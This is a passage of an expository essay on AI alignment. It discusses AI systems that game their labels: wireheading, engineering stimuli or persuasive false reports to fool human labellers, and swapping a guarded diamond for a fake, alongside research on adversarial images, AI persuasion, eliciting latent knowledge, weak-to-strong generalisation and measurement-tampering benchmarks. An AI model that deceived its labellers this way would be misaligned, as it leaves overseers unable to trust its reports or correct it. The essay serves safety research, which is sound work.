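Hibbard's fix, which computes utility from the AI's beliefs about the world, has the same limit. Everitt and colleagues conclude that it prevents tampering with inputs only if the reward function can determine from those beliefs whether the AI has completed the task. An AI that builds flashing lights correctly believes that there is a display on the riverbank and no bridge, but its classifier still counts this as success.

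Some writers use "wireheading" more broadly. Demski's "hard problem of wireheading", for example, covers cases where an AI manipulates whatever defines how much a person likes its plan. The narrower sense is more useful here because locking the control room might stop the robot but wouldn't stop the lights.

### How a small difference becomes a failure

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that User2 correctly labels 98% of real strawberries, missing a few that are pale or oddly shaped, and that the AI could engineer a stimulus with a 99.9% chance of getting the same label. A test of a few dozen objects might not reveal a difference this small.

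A planner that maximises the chance of the label makes only the stimulus, even though its goal agrees with the intended one on 98 of every 100 strawberries. It picks the object most likely to get the label, even if the other is almost as likely to get it. An AI that instead made each kind of object in proportion to its chance of getting the label would make almost equal numbers of both.

Yudkowsky calls this edge instantiation. When people give an agent a measure that sounds right, the outcome with the highest score tends to be an extreme case that they wouldn't recognise as what they meant. He cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. If only the label counts, whether the object is edible, or a fruit at all, is unconstrained, so the AI will give up both for the extra 1.9 percentage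 points.

Scoring the goal as a simple yes or no doesn't prevent this. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that must fill a cauldron and scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water doesn't raise the score. But the AI can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building more agents that keep refilling the cauldron in case one breaks down, and this floods the workshop.

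### When the AI would choose a real strawberry

The 98% figure is an average, but the AI can pick a bright red strawberry with a perfect shape and put it under good light. If that strawberry also has a 99.9% chance of being labelled a strawberry, the AI has no reason to engineer anything. The failure happens only if some other object is more likely to get the label than the best strawberry is.

Cost matters too, if the AI takes it into account. Suppose it values a guaranteed label at $1,000. The stimulus then has an expected value of $999 and an ordinary strawberry $980, so the AI will choose the strawberry if the stimulus costs over $19 more. That is plausible, since strawberries are cheap and an object designed around the quirks of one woman's visual system might be very expensive. But if the goal is hard to achieve, such as curing a disease, the AI could easily choose to convince people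 it has succeeded, because that may be much cheaper than finding a cure.

An AI that is unsure of its goal may also make a real burrito. In a discussion on Arbital, a commenter suggested that an AI could consider several possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be one, instead of the most burrito-like thing imaginable. The commenter added that this depends on the AI assigning good probabilities to those meanings.

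In the strawberry case, let *p* be the probability that the AI gives to the intended concept, and let the labelling hypothesis have the rest. A real strawberry satisfies the intended concept for certain and the labelling hypothesis 98% of the time. The stimulus satisfies only the labelling hypothesis. The AI prefers the strawberry when

*p* + 0.98(1 − *p*) > 0.999(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is greater than about 1.9%. So even a small remaining belief in strawberries is enough, because a real strawberry does well on both hypotheses. This protection disappears if the evidence makes the labelling hypothesis a million times as probable as the intended concept, as happened in the calculation with 500 labels.

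The AI also has to find the stimulus before it can choose it. An AI that considers only the local supermarkets will buy a strawberry even if flashing lights would satisfy its goal better. Arbital describes conservative planning, in which an AI prefers plans that resemble the ones people have already approved. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* proposes measuring, in "bits of unnaturalness", how far an AI has strayed from ordinary cases, based on how likely natural processes were to produce a burrito from the range the AI can make. On this view, a one-in-a-million burrito, at about 20 bits, is unlikely to be dangerous. A display tuned to make people press a button would probably be far less likely than that to arise by accident.

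Telling the AI to accept any good enough plan is less reliable. If it accepts any plan with a 95% chance of getting the label, both the strawberry and the stimulus pass. The choice then depends on how the AI generates and sorts its plans. Yudkowsky points out that a single step that optimises strongly for something else, such as saving disk space, could favour the stimulus.

An AI's search for options may not stay narrow, either. The AI could have the labelling hypothesis as its goal from the start and still buy strawberries for years because it knew of no better option. Once it could design stimuli, its behavior would change even though its goal had not.

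### The goal that leaves nothing to make

Demski's version of the wrong goal refers only to the situations that people recorded and labelled for this system. In *Extensions and Intensions*, Yudkowsky gives a similar category, the sentences containing the made-up word "huragaloni" that he had published as of February 4, 2008. His example showed readers every member of the category. A new sentence written with that word today would not belong to it.

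An AI with a goal like this gains nothing from flashing lights or a new bridge, because neither is one of the recorded situations, however convincing the lights are. On the strictest reading, those situations are in the past and the AI can't add to them, so every plan scores the same and what the AI does depends on how its designers told it to break ties.

Under looser readings of the goal, the AI would have something to do. If the recorded situations satisfy the goal whenever they recur, the AI might build exact copies of the recorded bridges. If they satisfy it only while the originals last, it might protect the original bridges. If anything entered in the training records satisfies it, the AI might add entries to those records, which would be another form of wireheading.

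This goal would usually be easy to notice, because a classifier that held it would reject a sound bridge that nobody had recorded yet and so fail the first test on new examples. But it is hard to remove by training. The AI can state it briefly by pointing to the records, and the designers can't rule it out with a negative example unless they label the same recorded situation both positive and negative. Demski needed the goal only as a counterexample, so it didn't have to be dangerous.

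## Can a stimulus make people label something wrongly?

An AI whose only goal is to get the label will still choose a real strawberry if nothing else is more likely to get it. The argument therefore depends on whether people can be led to label things wrongly, and how reliably.

User2 would certainly press her button for a good wax strawberry. It is much harder to say whether flashing lights could make her press it, and the evidence gets weaker as stimuli become less like the wax strawberry and more like the lights. It also matters whether a stimulus still works if she can look for as long as she likes, ask someone else to look, or pick the object up. A wax strawberry might still fool her after a long look and a second opinion, but it wouldn't if she bit into it.

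### Look-alikes and exaggerated eggs

A look-alike copies the visible features of the real thing, so people will usually label it no more often than the real thing. An exaggerated copy can get the label more often. The Dutch biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs rather than their own. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill, and he and a colleague found that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call an exaggerated object like this a supernormal stimulus, because it gets a stronger response than the natural one it imitates.

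These birds were under no time pressure, and sitting on a plaster egg didn't deter them. A second bird probably wouldn't have corrected the mistake, since it would have responded to the same cues. An animal can therefore prefer a fake to the real object even after inspecting it closely, at least when it relies on a few simple cues such as size and color.

Some writers think junk food and pornography exploit people in the same way. But someone who prefers crisps to apples doesn't believe that crisps are apples. An exaggerated stimulus can change what people want without changing what they think it is, so it is a bigger problem when labellers are asked "which of these is better?" than when they are asked "is this a strawberry?"

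*Visual Persuasion* (2026) gives a modern example with people. The researchers optimised images so that vision-language models, which are AI systems that take both pictures and text, would choose them. They then showed the images to people, who were substantially more likely to pick the optimised versions than the originals. This is close to Steiner's "marketing examples", although the people were choosing between options rather than identifying objects.

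### Photographs altered to mislead a glance

A more direct test is to alter a photograph and see whether people name the wrong object. Computer vision researchers had known for years that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They call the altered image an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested whether such changes also affect people.

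The researchers couldn't calculate which changes to an image would best fool a human brain, so they used ten neural networks as stand-ins, each with an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They searched for changes that would make the networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. No pixel value could change by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, a large enough change for a viewer to notice. Each of 38 people then saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing, and chose between two labels.

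Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photos than on the originals. To check whether the changes had simply made the photos worse, the researchers also turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photo. This kept the amount of distortion the same but destroyed the pattern's effect on the networks. Twenty-two of the 35 people did worse with the pattern the right way up than with it flipped. A later analysis by an overlapping team, with the same numbers of participants, estimated that across all the categories, people made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often on average with the pattern the right way up than with it flipped.

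In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, people might see an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the intended label more often than chance, so the changes had steered their answers toward that label.

But the effect depended heavily on the time limit. Elsayed and colleagues say the changes were generally too small to alter the answers of people who could look for as long as they liked. They suggest that people with more time may be able to correct the error, or may be just as vulnerable to other images that no one can find using these networks.

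### Smaller changes and longer looks

The later analysis, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), also includes an untimed version of the cat and dog test. People mislabeled 13.5% of the altered photos and 8.9% of the control photos. The researchers warn that the large changes may have hidden details people needed to tell the animals apart, so this small difference may not be the effect they were looking for.

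The main experiments used much smaller changes, of at most 2 to 16 levels per pixel value. In each experiment, nearly 400 participants looked at two almost identical versions of a photo for as long as they wanted and chose which looked more like, say, a cat, even when the photo showed an omelette. They chose the version that the networks scored higher for that label more often than chance, by 3 to 7 percentage points depending on the experiment.

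In one experiment with changes of only 2 levels, people agreed with the intended direction on 52% of trials, while a neural network that had not helped to create the images agreed on 85.3%. When people had to say what a single altered photo showed, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. A viewer with time to look may feel that one omelette is slightly more catlike than another, but still knows that both are omelettes.

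This bias could matter if people train an AI by comparing pairs of outputs, because a shift of a few points can decide between two options that are otherwise equally good. But it couldn't make someone who is looking for cats label an omelette as a cat.

Even agreement between people and networks can be misleading. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that people with only a few answers to choose from often matched a network's label by guessing from superficial features such as color. Once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement dropped to near chance. Their criticism applies mainly to earlier work on strange synthetic images. Veerabadran and colleagues guarded against such guessing by asking different questions about the same pair of pictures and checking that the answers changed.

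### Photographs altered with robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports the largest effects. The study used "robustified" networks, which are trained on adversarial examples until small changes no longer mislead them. The changes that still mislead these networks look more meaningful to people.

The researchers measured the total size of a change across the whole image. Their main limit was 30 units, while two unrelated photos typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly, a 30-unit change shifts each pixel value by about 20 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. That is above the maximum in the omelette experiments and below the maximum in the brief-flash experiments, but this method could also concentrate the change where it mattered most.

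The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then had unlimited time to choose from nine categories, including dog, frog, crab and insect. When the researchers altered a photo to disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers failed to name the original animal. When they aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations made using ordinary networks had almost no such effect, and neither did blending in a photo of the target animal within the same limit on how much the image could change.

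The method worked from almost any starting picture, including photos from social media, where it achieved 55%. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. That is reassuring, but a careful labeller might look for ten seconds.

It is also unclear whether these people made a mistake. If somebody repaints a photo of a dog to give it the eyes and skin of a frog, "frog" may be a fair description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues kept their changes small partly to avoid this problem, and noted that anyone who wants to fool viewers without a time limit will need a better standard of truth than human labels. For a strawberry on a pedestal, the standard can be whether the fruit is actually there. A label based on the altered photo would then be wrong about the pedestal even if it described the photo accurately.

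*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that robust networks can steer people at will. The researchers generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust networks labeled differently. For example, one network might label an image a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each of the four networks matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

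The average had to be 50%, because any answer matches one network in the pair and contradicts the other. But no network stood out. If one had been a good model of human vision, people's answers would have matched it more often than the others. Seventeen other robust networks that weren't used to make the images matched people's labels 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An AI that used one of the original four networks to predict its labellers' answers could have been very confident about these images and still been wrong about half the time.

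### Would a second person see the same thing?

In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, the majority answer from other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. When people perceive things in the same way, a second observer will usually give the same answer as the first, whether or not it is right.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to divide people by generating handwritten digits between two numbers, such as a 3 that might be a 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 participants. For almost 80% of the images, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits.

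They then tuned networks to individual participants. These predicted a person's answers about five percentage points better than a network tuned to the whole group. The researchers used two such networks to make digits that one participant should read one way and the other another way, and report that these worked significantly better than random images.

A second observer therefore offers some protection against a stimulus that relies on one person's quirks. It offers much less if the designer can model both observers and look for a stimulus that they both label wrongly.

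None of these experiments gave participants an object to handle. A person standing in front of the pedestal could walk around it, and an image that works only from one angle or at one size would probably fail. But people who label data for AI systems often see only a picture, so they may be unable to inspect the object this way.

### Talking people into a label

An AI could also leave the object alone and change the labeller's mind about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something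 unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
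| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win a bonus of up to £1,000. The researchers gave the coached group a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

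The most important result for labelling is that participants were almost no more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. A labeller who depends on the AI's own account of what it has done could therefore label its actions wrongly.

Even so, an average change of about 13 points on a 100-point scale is far from controlling people's opinions. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 52% still didn't support it after talking to the AI. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade people, whereas the chatbots that misled their raters learned to do so during training. And people may be easier to persuade about a policy proposal than about whether there is a strawberry in front of them, because they can check for the strawberry.

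When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would come too late to protect a label, which the AI receives as soon as the person gives it. The fourth experiment found a similar pattern with donations. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. When participants made a second donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvasser had a detectable effect, but the charity had already received the first donation.

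A second observer would need to stay out of the conversation. The AI had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic and political groups the researchers examined, so another person who heard the same arguments would probably be persuaded in the same direction. Someone who saw only the strawberry would be a much better check.

### Flashing lights

Steiner's flashing lights are the most speculative kind of stimulus, though light can affect people in ways that bypass their judgement. In 1997, an episode of the Pokémon cartoon caused seizures in 685 Japanese children, according to *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*. The scene responsible flashed red and blue about 12 times a second. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* gives its length as six seconds, while *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* gives four.

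In the second of those medical reports, 76% of the cases were first seizures. Most of these viewers therefore had no obvious reason to think they were at risk, and asking about earlier seizures would not have identified them.

The flashing still triggered seizures only in a susceptible minority, and the television they watched on also mattered. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* describes a study of the home televisions of 13 photosensitive children. The televisions of the children who had seizures during the episode gave off more long-wavelength red light than those of the children who didn't. Broadcasters now follow rules that limit flashes faster than three per second over more than a quarter of the screen, and seizures from television fell in Japan after the rules came in.

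This kind of stimulus would be more dangerous the longer someone looked at it. A second observer would probably be unaffected and would immediately see that something was wrong. Handling the screen wouldn't help, because the viewer has no false belief to correct.

But a seizure wouldn't necessarily produce a "yes". It might throw User2's hand onto the button, but it could just as easily stop her from reaching it. To get that label, the lights would have to cause one particular action and leave her able to carry it out.

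The closest result to that precision comes from monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of sites in the part of the macaque brain that handles high-level vision. They then used a neural network to design almost invisible changes to photos, each meant to excite one site without affecting its neighbors. The next day, one site fired an average of 514 times a second for the altered photos, compared with 54 to 294 for the originals. Activity at the neighboring sites usually changed very little.

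That is remarkable control over a few sites, but the researchers measured brain activity, not what the monkeys thought they saw. They also had to record from those sites with electrodes the day before, which an AI watching User2 through a webcam couldn't do.

*NeuroVolve* (2025) describes images designed to excite the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and tests them on six people in a scanner. Its system produced mostly faces with strong expressions, such as wide smiles with visible teeth. Psychologists already associated such faces with amygdala activity, so the search found a familiar kind of image rather than a hidden trigger.

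### How close is this to an arbitrary label?

To compel an arbitrary label, an AI would have to make an attentive person apply any label to any object. The experiments with robust networks come closest, since they shifted people's answers for almost any picture towards any of eight wrong categories. But they used photos that people saw for less than a second, and about 40% of answers still weren't the intended category. An AI that had to choose between a stimulus with a 60% chance of getting the label and a real strawberry with a 98% chance would fetch the strawberry.

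Only Tinbergen's birds clearly treated a fake as a better example than the real thing. The next closest result is that people preferred optimised images, but they were expressing a preference rather than labelling what they saw. None of these experiments shows people identifying an engineered object as a strawberry more reliably than they identify a good strawberry, which is what the AI would need if both were easy to obtain.

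Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because they searched with imperfect models of human vision. A future AI with better models and many chances to test its stimuli on people might produce much larger effects. But four robust networks failed to predict human choices, which suggests that this wouldn't be easy.

When the real goal is hard to reach, such as curing a disease, a persuasive report full of claims that nobody checks might be enough for an AI to get a false label. The evidence is good enough to take this risk seriously wherever labellers see only a picture or the AI's own description. There is no comparable evidence that a display of lights could make anyone who saw it press the button.

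## Do models trained on human labels learn the truth or what the labeller believes?

When labellers see only a camera image, some of their labels will be wrong in ways that a model could learn to predict. The model's answers might then match what is really in front of the camera, or what a person looking at the image would believe is there. This question concerns only the model's representations and its answers, so researchers can study it without an AI that acts on what it has learned.

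### A vault, a diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch through a camera but can't follow what all the machinery does. For each plan the AI considers, a model predicts what the camera will show. People judge which of these videos look good, and the AI carries out a plan whose video passes. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake passes as easily as one that stops a robber.

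The prediction model must represent the swap in some form, or it couldn't correctly predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and his co-authors therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the prediction model's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure what happened, and hope it will keep answering truthfully in scenes too complicated for them to follow.

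Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the prediction model represents into human terms. If the model tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer. This is the same shortcut as the lookup in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*.

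Suppose the training set contains the first three scenes below, and the AI later produces the fourth. For each scene, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| Scene | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steel door stops the robber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber walks out with the diamond | No | No | No |
| The robber takes the diamond and clumsily tapes a photo of it over the lens | No | No | No |
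| The AI swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Yes, if anyone labelled it | No | Yes |

Both reporters match the labels in all three training scenes, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They would give different answers for the fourth scene, but the person watching would label it "yes", so adding it to the training set would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. For most of their argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that people label every training scene correctly.

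They rejected any training scheme once they could describe a plausible case in which it failed, and they applied the same test to several training penalties meant to favour the direct translator. Their argument shows that training on the labels could produce a human simulator, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

To test this, researchers need labels with realistic mistakes, and they need to know the right answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, met both requirements by using a small language model as the labeller. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the larger model (the student) becomes more accurate than the smaller one (its supervisor).

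They measured success by how much of the gap in accuracy the student closed:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student that copies its supervisor exactly recovers none of the gap, and a student that reaches 75% recovers half of it.

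In 2026, hand-tuned methods still recovered little of the gap on the important task of judging which of two chatbot replies is better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small Qwen model to supervise one about eight times as large. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97% within five days.

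The student could therefore reach almost full accuracy despite its faulty labels. But the agents could have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked, which would be impossible if nobody knew those answers. They also found shortcuts. On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which is no help in working out how to learn from a weak supervisor.

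One of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the supervisor is to mislabel each kind of example and combines this with the student's own prediction. It treats the labels as reports from someone who makes predictable mistakes, not as the truth. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with a different set of preferences, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they drew those preferences out badly, because they only asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

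The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied widely by task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
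| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, so they weren't just imitating them. But the students did worst on the task that most resembles how companies train chatbots. Wen and colleagues' hand-tuned result of 23% comes from the same kind of task, which suggests that this weakness wasn't limited to the models of 2023.

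Students can also do worse than their supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that this often happens with plain training when the kind of data changes. Their method learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, and it beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data. The vault example involves a change like this, because people label simple scenes and then rely on the reporter in complicated ones.

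### Which mistakes do students copy?

In the GPT-4 experiments, students given plain training often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%, they share a wrong answer on at least 10%.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when data is limited. In initial experiments, they also found that students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. An error that follows a pattern can therefore still be hard to copy if the student has no simple way to represent the pattern.

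Human errors may be much easier for a model to copy than those of a small language model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have clear representations of human behavior, whereas the student models in their experiments may not have had similarly clear representations of a small language model's behavior. Their experiments could therefore understate how likely models are to imitate human labellers.

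Copying also depends on whether other examples reveal the mistake. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), recent theory holds that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. For instance, a student might correct for one wrong label if it represents that example as similar to many others with correct labels. If the supervisor mislabels the whole group, the group has no correct labels to reveal the mistake. More data may not help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes a mathematical setting in which a model trained briefly on biased labels does not reach the right answers, however many examples it gets.

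Longer training can make a student copy more of its supervisor's mistakes. A student that fitted an unlimited supply of weak labels would reproduce every mistake and do no better than its supervisor. The students in the GPT-4 experiments had a limited supply, but when they were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy on the ChatGPT task often rose at first and then fell, well before they had seen every example once. They must therefore have been learning the supervisor's patterns of error, since they had no chance to memorise particular labels through repetition.

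Stopping training at the best moment would typically have recovered another 5 percentage points of the gap on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against too much training, based on mathematical limits on the student's error.

What the student had already learned made the biggest difference. Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered on the language benchmarks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer mistakes, and in a few settings it matched the truth more closely than its training labels. Smaller students did slightly worse with this change,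 presumably because their predictions were less reliable. Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a method that relied heavily on the student's own predictions. It worked on maths but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task where a model's prior knowledge doesn't help. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then asked a Llama model which poem was better without telling it the rule or giving it any labels. The model couldn't discover the rule because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A student model would have to learn a preference like this entirely from labels, so it couldn't use prior knowledge to correct errors in them.

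The same researchers also collected labels from five people on a task where the model was far better than they were. Only 60% of the labels were right on the test examples, and prompting the model with human labels failed to bring out its full ability. Checking the labels for contradictions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they were perfectly consistent.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses finding out whether the strong model already knows the answer. On familiar tasks it often does, because people have written the answer down in text it was trained on. Burns and colleagues point out that this may make their results too optimistic, since knowledge that people don't have could be harder to draw out of a model.

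### Looking for the truth inside the model

A model that gives a labeller's wrong answer may still represent the right one. Researchers look for the right answer with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If one pattern in those numbers reliably showed whether a statement was true, a probe could use it to detect the truth regardless of the model's answer.

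The latest tests are discouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried a range of probes and prompting methods that used no correct labels for the task itself. They tested these on Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024. The researchers gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem and marked one of the two at random, for instance by adding punctuation, changing the tense or mentioning a character who agreed with it. The marks made the methods less accurate, especially when the mark stood out strongly to the model.

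In another test, the methods had to sort political statements into true and false. Most of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead, even though the prompt asked about factual correctness. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same label, or when some of the questions had no definite answer. Combining several methods helped somewhat, but nothing worked reliably. The models tested were fairly small, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might behave differently.

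Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had explained why this might happen. They examined contrast-consistent search, a method that tries to find a model's knowledge without any labels. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Let *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements. The method adjusts the probe to make this sum as small as possible across all the questions:

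[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when the probe gives one of the two statements a probability of zero. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would therefore score zero.

A probe that tracked any other yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether a character called Alice liked a film, would also make both terms zero. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term becomes (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the second is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. This proves that such probes exist, but not that the method will find them.

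Researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added a line with Alice's opinion, chosen at random, and told the model that she was an expert whom everyone copied. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods then accurately predicted Alice's opinion, but not whether the review was positive. Even ending each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" reduced the methods' accuracy on the reviews to chance.

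A subtler version did not state Alice's opinion of the final example. In the earlier examples, she classified texts correctly, except for those about companies, which she deliberately misclassified because she disliked capitalism. For companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

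These probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, in the film experiment, the probe might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt. But they expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what people write. Adding more consistency tests might not distinguish these beliefs from the truth, since a person's mistaken beliefs can be consistent too.

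### Bob's wrong answers

Probes do better when they are trained on some answers that people know are right. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model that sees Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

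They then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output are the same for Alice, so, as with the vault, a probe could have learned either. In the models' middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best type recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's errors and the truth, and 75% when trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. Some probes on later layers followed the model's output instead.

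In the harder test, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. The method needs no labels, so it can use questions whose answers nobody knows, but here the extra questions made it worse.

The quirky models' training strongly favoured representing the truth, because they needed it to answer for Alice. Training a model only on Bob's labels would not create this pressure, although the model might still represent the right answers because of its earlier training. It also helped the probes that Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones came from the same dataset. Canavan and colleagues tested a probe trained on a different and much easier task, deciding which of two numbers was larger, and it was not reliable on their maths problems either.

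Even if a probe can't recover the right answer, another method may detect that something is wrong. Mallen and colleagues trained a detector of unusual patterns on Alice's easy questions alone. It had about a 95% chance of rating a random hard question for Bob as more unusual than a random hard question for Alice. With a warning like this, the vault's owner could know to distrust an answer without knowing where the diamond was.

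### Telling a real diamond from a fake

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault as short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, and then a "protector" and a "robber" make changes. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three checks, for instance by putting in a rock of the same hardness and rewriting the functions that report the shininess and the description.

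The training set had 5,000 simple programs in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 that were more complicated. In 10% of the complicated programs, all three measurements indicated a diamond that wasn't there. The models had to learn to tell these fakes from real diamonds without seeing a correct label for a complicated program. A model that learned only to predict the measurements would be equivalent to a human simulator.

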